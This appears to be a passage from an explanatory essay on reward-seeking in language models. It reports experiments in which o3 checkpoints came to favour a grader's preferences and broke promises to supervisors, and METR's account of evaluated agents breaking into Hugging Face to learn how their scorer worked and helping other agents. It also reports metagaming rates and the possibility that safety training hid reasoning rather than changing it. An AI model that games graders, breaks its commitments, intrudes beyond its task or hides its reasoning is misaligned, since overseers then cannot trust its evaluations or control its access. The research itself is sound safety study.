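They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks might infer that users did too, and use them to please the users. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so there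 was no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests.

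They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3, with three features of coding style and 14 sets of tests. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little. Growing deference to authority in general would not explain this pattern.

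Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a task that it could finish only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
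| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9% once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is close to Turner's choice between reward and the task, and the late checkpoint mostly chose the grader's approval over the developer's wishes.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained in a setting where cheating on programming tests earned reward. On a set of short programming tasks, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the training taught them something more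 general than those cheats.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, but weaker evidence about how common the result is. The increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training. Learning from the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The definition includes models that seek approval as a means to something else, so a positive result does not show that reward is a final goal.

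### The agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. These agents still sought a passing score, and broke in hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

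METR had other AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it seemed to be finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

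The agents resemble reward-seekers in prioritizing the score over doing the task as intended, often while recognizing that they were going outside the task. But the score came from an evaluation, so it was at most a stand-in for the reward they had received in training. They also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. A model that pursues reward has to act on its beliefs about how scoring works, which can be false.

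Some behaviour does not fit an agent that cares only about its own reward. Several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to obtain information for others. Some believed they had little left to lose, but one still had a very large budget for its task. They may have cared about shared success, or training may have given them a habit of cooperation unrelated to scores. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings cannot show which explanation is correct.

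### Ordinary use

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, would be exasperating to work with if it pursued reward everywhere. The post's author discusses software design with the model almost every day and hardly ever sees it cheat or waste time looking for a grader that does not exist.

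The post distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Some language models have annoying verbal habits, perhaps because an automatic judge scored them highly in training. If a user explains that these habits are unwelcome, the model will agree but keep using them, much like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it no longer wants. A model that was trying to please the user, or even a judge standing in for the user, would stop.

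A commenter who had worked on the o3 experiments objected that models often do cheat in everyday programming, and cited the experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. The post's author replied that he already accepted this, and that his claim was about how much the behaviour depends on context. So the two positions are closer than they first appear. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

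After manual review, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in deployment in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its internal coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures count only reasoning that a model put into words. Good behaviour in ordinary use also has more than one possible explanation. Another commenter suggests that when a model cannot guess how a complex grader works, doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well. A model trained this way might be helpful because it cares about users, or because helpfulness is its best guess at what earns reward.

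Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do once rewards stop. It might behave as if it were still in training, since it could never be sure that training had ended. In that case, even a long record of good behaviour in deployment would not reveal the model's goal.

### A goal that training produces

The designer supplies the reward function, and training produces any goals the agent has. The agent may pursue what the function rewards, like a robot that tries to collect cans, or something that accompanied the reward, like the agent that ran to the right. Its goals may instead concern the grader, as in the late checkpoint of o3, or it may have only habits and no goals.

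Training produces goals and knowledge by the same process. Each update changes the parameters that made an action likely. In an agent that picks up trash, these may be parameters that help it recognize trash or parameters that incline it to pick trash up. The update formula does not separate these into a world model and a goal.

The promise-breaking experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a change of goal from a change of knowledge. The researchers gave the late checkpoint new beliefs but no new rewards, and it went from usually breaking its promise to usually keeping it. One interpretation is that its goal was always to satisfy the grader and only its knowledge changed. In that case the goal was stable but never included honesty. Another is that the model had a goal of finishing tasks and lost it when its beliefs changed, which would mean its goals depended on what it knew.

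When the reward changes later in training, the new updates act on the tendencies that earlier training left behind, so the change does not simply replace one goal with another. The released o3, which had been through safety training, metagamed in 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying records, down from 54.9% at the late checkpoint. In a test with an impossible programming task, the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Misbehaviour in the first test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasoning down.
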